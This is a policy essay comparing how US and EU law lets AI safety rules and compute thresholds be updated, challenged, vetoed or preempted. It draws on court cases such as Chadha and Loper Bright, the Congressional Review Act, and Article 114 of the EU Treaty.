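When a US law sets no date, judges ask whether a delay is unreasonable. They consider how long it has lasted, whether lives or only money are at stake, and what else the agency has to do. They can tolerate very long delays. In 2004 a federal appeals court ordered an energy regulator to answer a petition that had been pending for more than six years. Some courts apply the same balancing test even when an agency has missed a deadline, so a date in the law doesn't guarantee a quick order.

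More people can sue in the US than in the EU, but a plaintiff needs a concrete injury. An organisation that couldn't get a verifier's licence because the Under Secretary hadn't written the rules would have a good case. A safety group would find it harder to show that missing framework requirements had harmed its members, since courts usually consider a catastrophe that hasn't happened too speculative. It would have a stronger case if the Under Secretary failed to publish the threshold decisions, because courts sometimes count it as an injury when an agency withholds information it must publish by law. The group couldn't make that argument about the yearly review of framework requirements, because the Under Secretary can keep it private.

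Anyone can also petition a US agency to issue or change a regulation, and a court can review a refusal. *Massachusetts v. EPA* began with a 1999 petition asking the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2007. Eight years would be far too slow for AI rules, but a petition at least forces officials to give reasons. Companies and campaigners can't easily make the Commission explain its decisions about the threshold.

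### How legislators can stop an update

Either Parliament or the Council can block a new EU threshold on its own. Congress couldn't give one of its chambers the same power. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a provision that let either chamber cancel the government's decision to allow a person to stay in the country. The House had cancelled the decision about Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court struck down the provision, holding that a vote that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the president. A court would also strike down a provision in the FRONTIER Act if it let the House alone veto a higher threshold.

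Congress has the Congressional Review Act of 1996 instead. Agencies must send Congress their new regulations, and for a limited period it can pass a resolution overturning one by a simple majority in each chamber, without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. The president can veto the resolution.

Presidents rarely approve the repeal of their own administration's regulations, so the Congressional Review Act matters most after an election, when a new Congress can still overturn regulations from roughly the last five months of the old one. Congress overturned only one regulation this way before 2017, but has overturned dozens since. If the Under Secretary issued strict framework requirements in October 2028, a new president and Congress could remove them in early 2029.

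They might also prevent a replacement. After Congress overturns a regulation, the agency can't reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it. In 2001 Congress overturned a regulation on repetitive strain injuries at work, and the government has never issued another general standard on the subject. The Under Secretary could end up with a legal duty to set minimum requirements for frameworks but no power to adopt any similar to those Congress had rejected. The Commission isn't restricted in this way. If Parliament vetoed a threshold of 10^26, the Commission could adopt 8 × 10^25 the following month, though Parliament could veto that too.

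EU legislators can thus block an update more easily than US legislators can, but the US method of blocking does more lasting damage. A US president who disliked the annual reviews might also make sure they led to nothing, because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary. The Commission is formally independent of national governments, but France and Germany have still pressed it for a higher threshold.

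### The EU may have a ceiling too

A member state that found the AI Act too weak might have as little freedom to pass stricter rules as California would under a federal ceiling. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to create a single market. According to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises the restriction.

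The Act leaves some room for national rules. Member states may restrict remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, more tightly than the Act does, and may give workers more protection when employers use AI. National security also remains their responsibility. But governments cannot use any of these exceptions to add safety duties for providers of general-purpose models.

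Article 114 has a narrow exception for a country that wants to introduce a stricter rule after harmonisation. The country needs new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, the problem must be specific to that country, and the Commission must approve the rule. The risk that a model could help with a biological weapon is neither an environmental problem nor specific to Denmark.

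The scope of this ceiling on national law is less certain. Recital 1 isn't binding, and it mentions AI systems but not models. The Court of Justice would ask whether the Act regulates the subject exhaustively, which it has apparently not yet decided for general-purpose models. The Act's detailed two-tier list of duties and the Commission's exclusive power to enforce them suggest that it does. A French law requiring every large model to have a shutdown mechanism would probably fail. A French waiting period for internal research would have a somewhat better chance, because the Act excludes research before release and so arguably leaves it to the member states.

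Governments can still act through other areas of law. In 2025, for example, Italy made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. But governments generally have to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and online services, and wait at least three months before adopting them. Courts won't enforce a rule if the government should have notified the Commission of it but didn't.

On this reading, the EU's ceiling covers more than the FRONTIER Act's, which applies to only three areas, and the EU's has no expiry date. If Congress adopted the "floor preemption" that Trahan called for in November, California would have considerably more freedom to regulate than France.

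The EU's ceiling on national rules is easier to accept than the proposed US one for two reasons. First, the Commission can tighten or loosen more of the rules under it, including by adding a single dangerous model to the upper tier. Second, national governments help make EU law, whereas US governors have no vote in Congress. Spain couldn't safely ban sexual deepfake systems alone, but it could propose a ban in the Council and threaten to block the Digital Omnibus if the ban was left out. Still, a member state needs a bill to amend and a majority to support the amendment, while a US state legislature that is free to act can pass a law on its own.

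### The case for leaving rules alone

There are good reasons to keep rules stable, although most of this comparison treats faster updating as better. Ripon Advance quoted Obernolte as wanting regulation that "keeps pace" with AI and also gives developers "clear rules of the road". These aims conflict, because a company that spends a year building a compliance team for one set of duties loses part of that investment if the duties change. Large companies can absorb that loss more easily than small ones, so frequent changes may protect the leading developers from competition.

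Stable rules are also easier to evaluate. If officials change the threshold, the tests and the reporting rules every year, they will struggle to tell which ones prevented harm.

Lobbying is also a concern for people who want stricter rules. Every review gives companies a new chance to argue for looser ones, while the people a future accident might hurt have no lobbyists in Brussels or Washington. Most of the known pressure on the EU threshold has been to raise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds in response to such pressure or leave them unchanged, but they could not lower them.

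Flexible powers can also produce reversals instead of progress. The US communications regulator adopted strict net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, mostly as control of the White House changed. In January 2025 an appeals court struck them down, relying on *Loper Bright*. In that decision the Supreme Court had complained that *Chevron* left people in an "eternal fog of uncertainty" because agencies could keep changing their interpretations. *Loper Bright* makes it harder for officials to stretch an old law to fit a new risk, but also for their successors to reinterpret that law until it has no effect.

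These arguments are much stronger for some parts of the rules than for others. Companies can plan for a decade around a duty to assess and reduce serious risks, even if the recommended tests change every few months. But as training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers a different group of companies every year, and a developer with a modest budget can end up with duties that legislators meant for the leading developers.

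Notice periods resolve part of the conflict. The Commission could raise the threshold at once and give companies six months' warning before lowering it. Six months is too long to wait when a model is dangerous, but the Commission can designate that model without changing the threshold.
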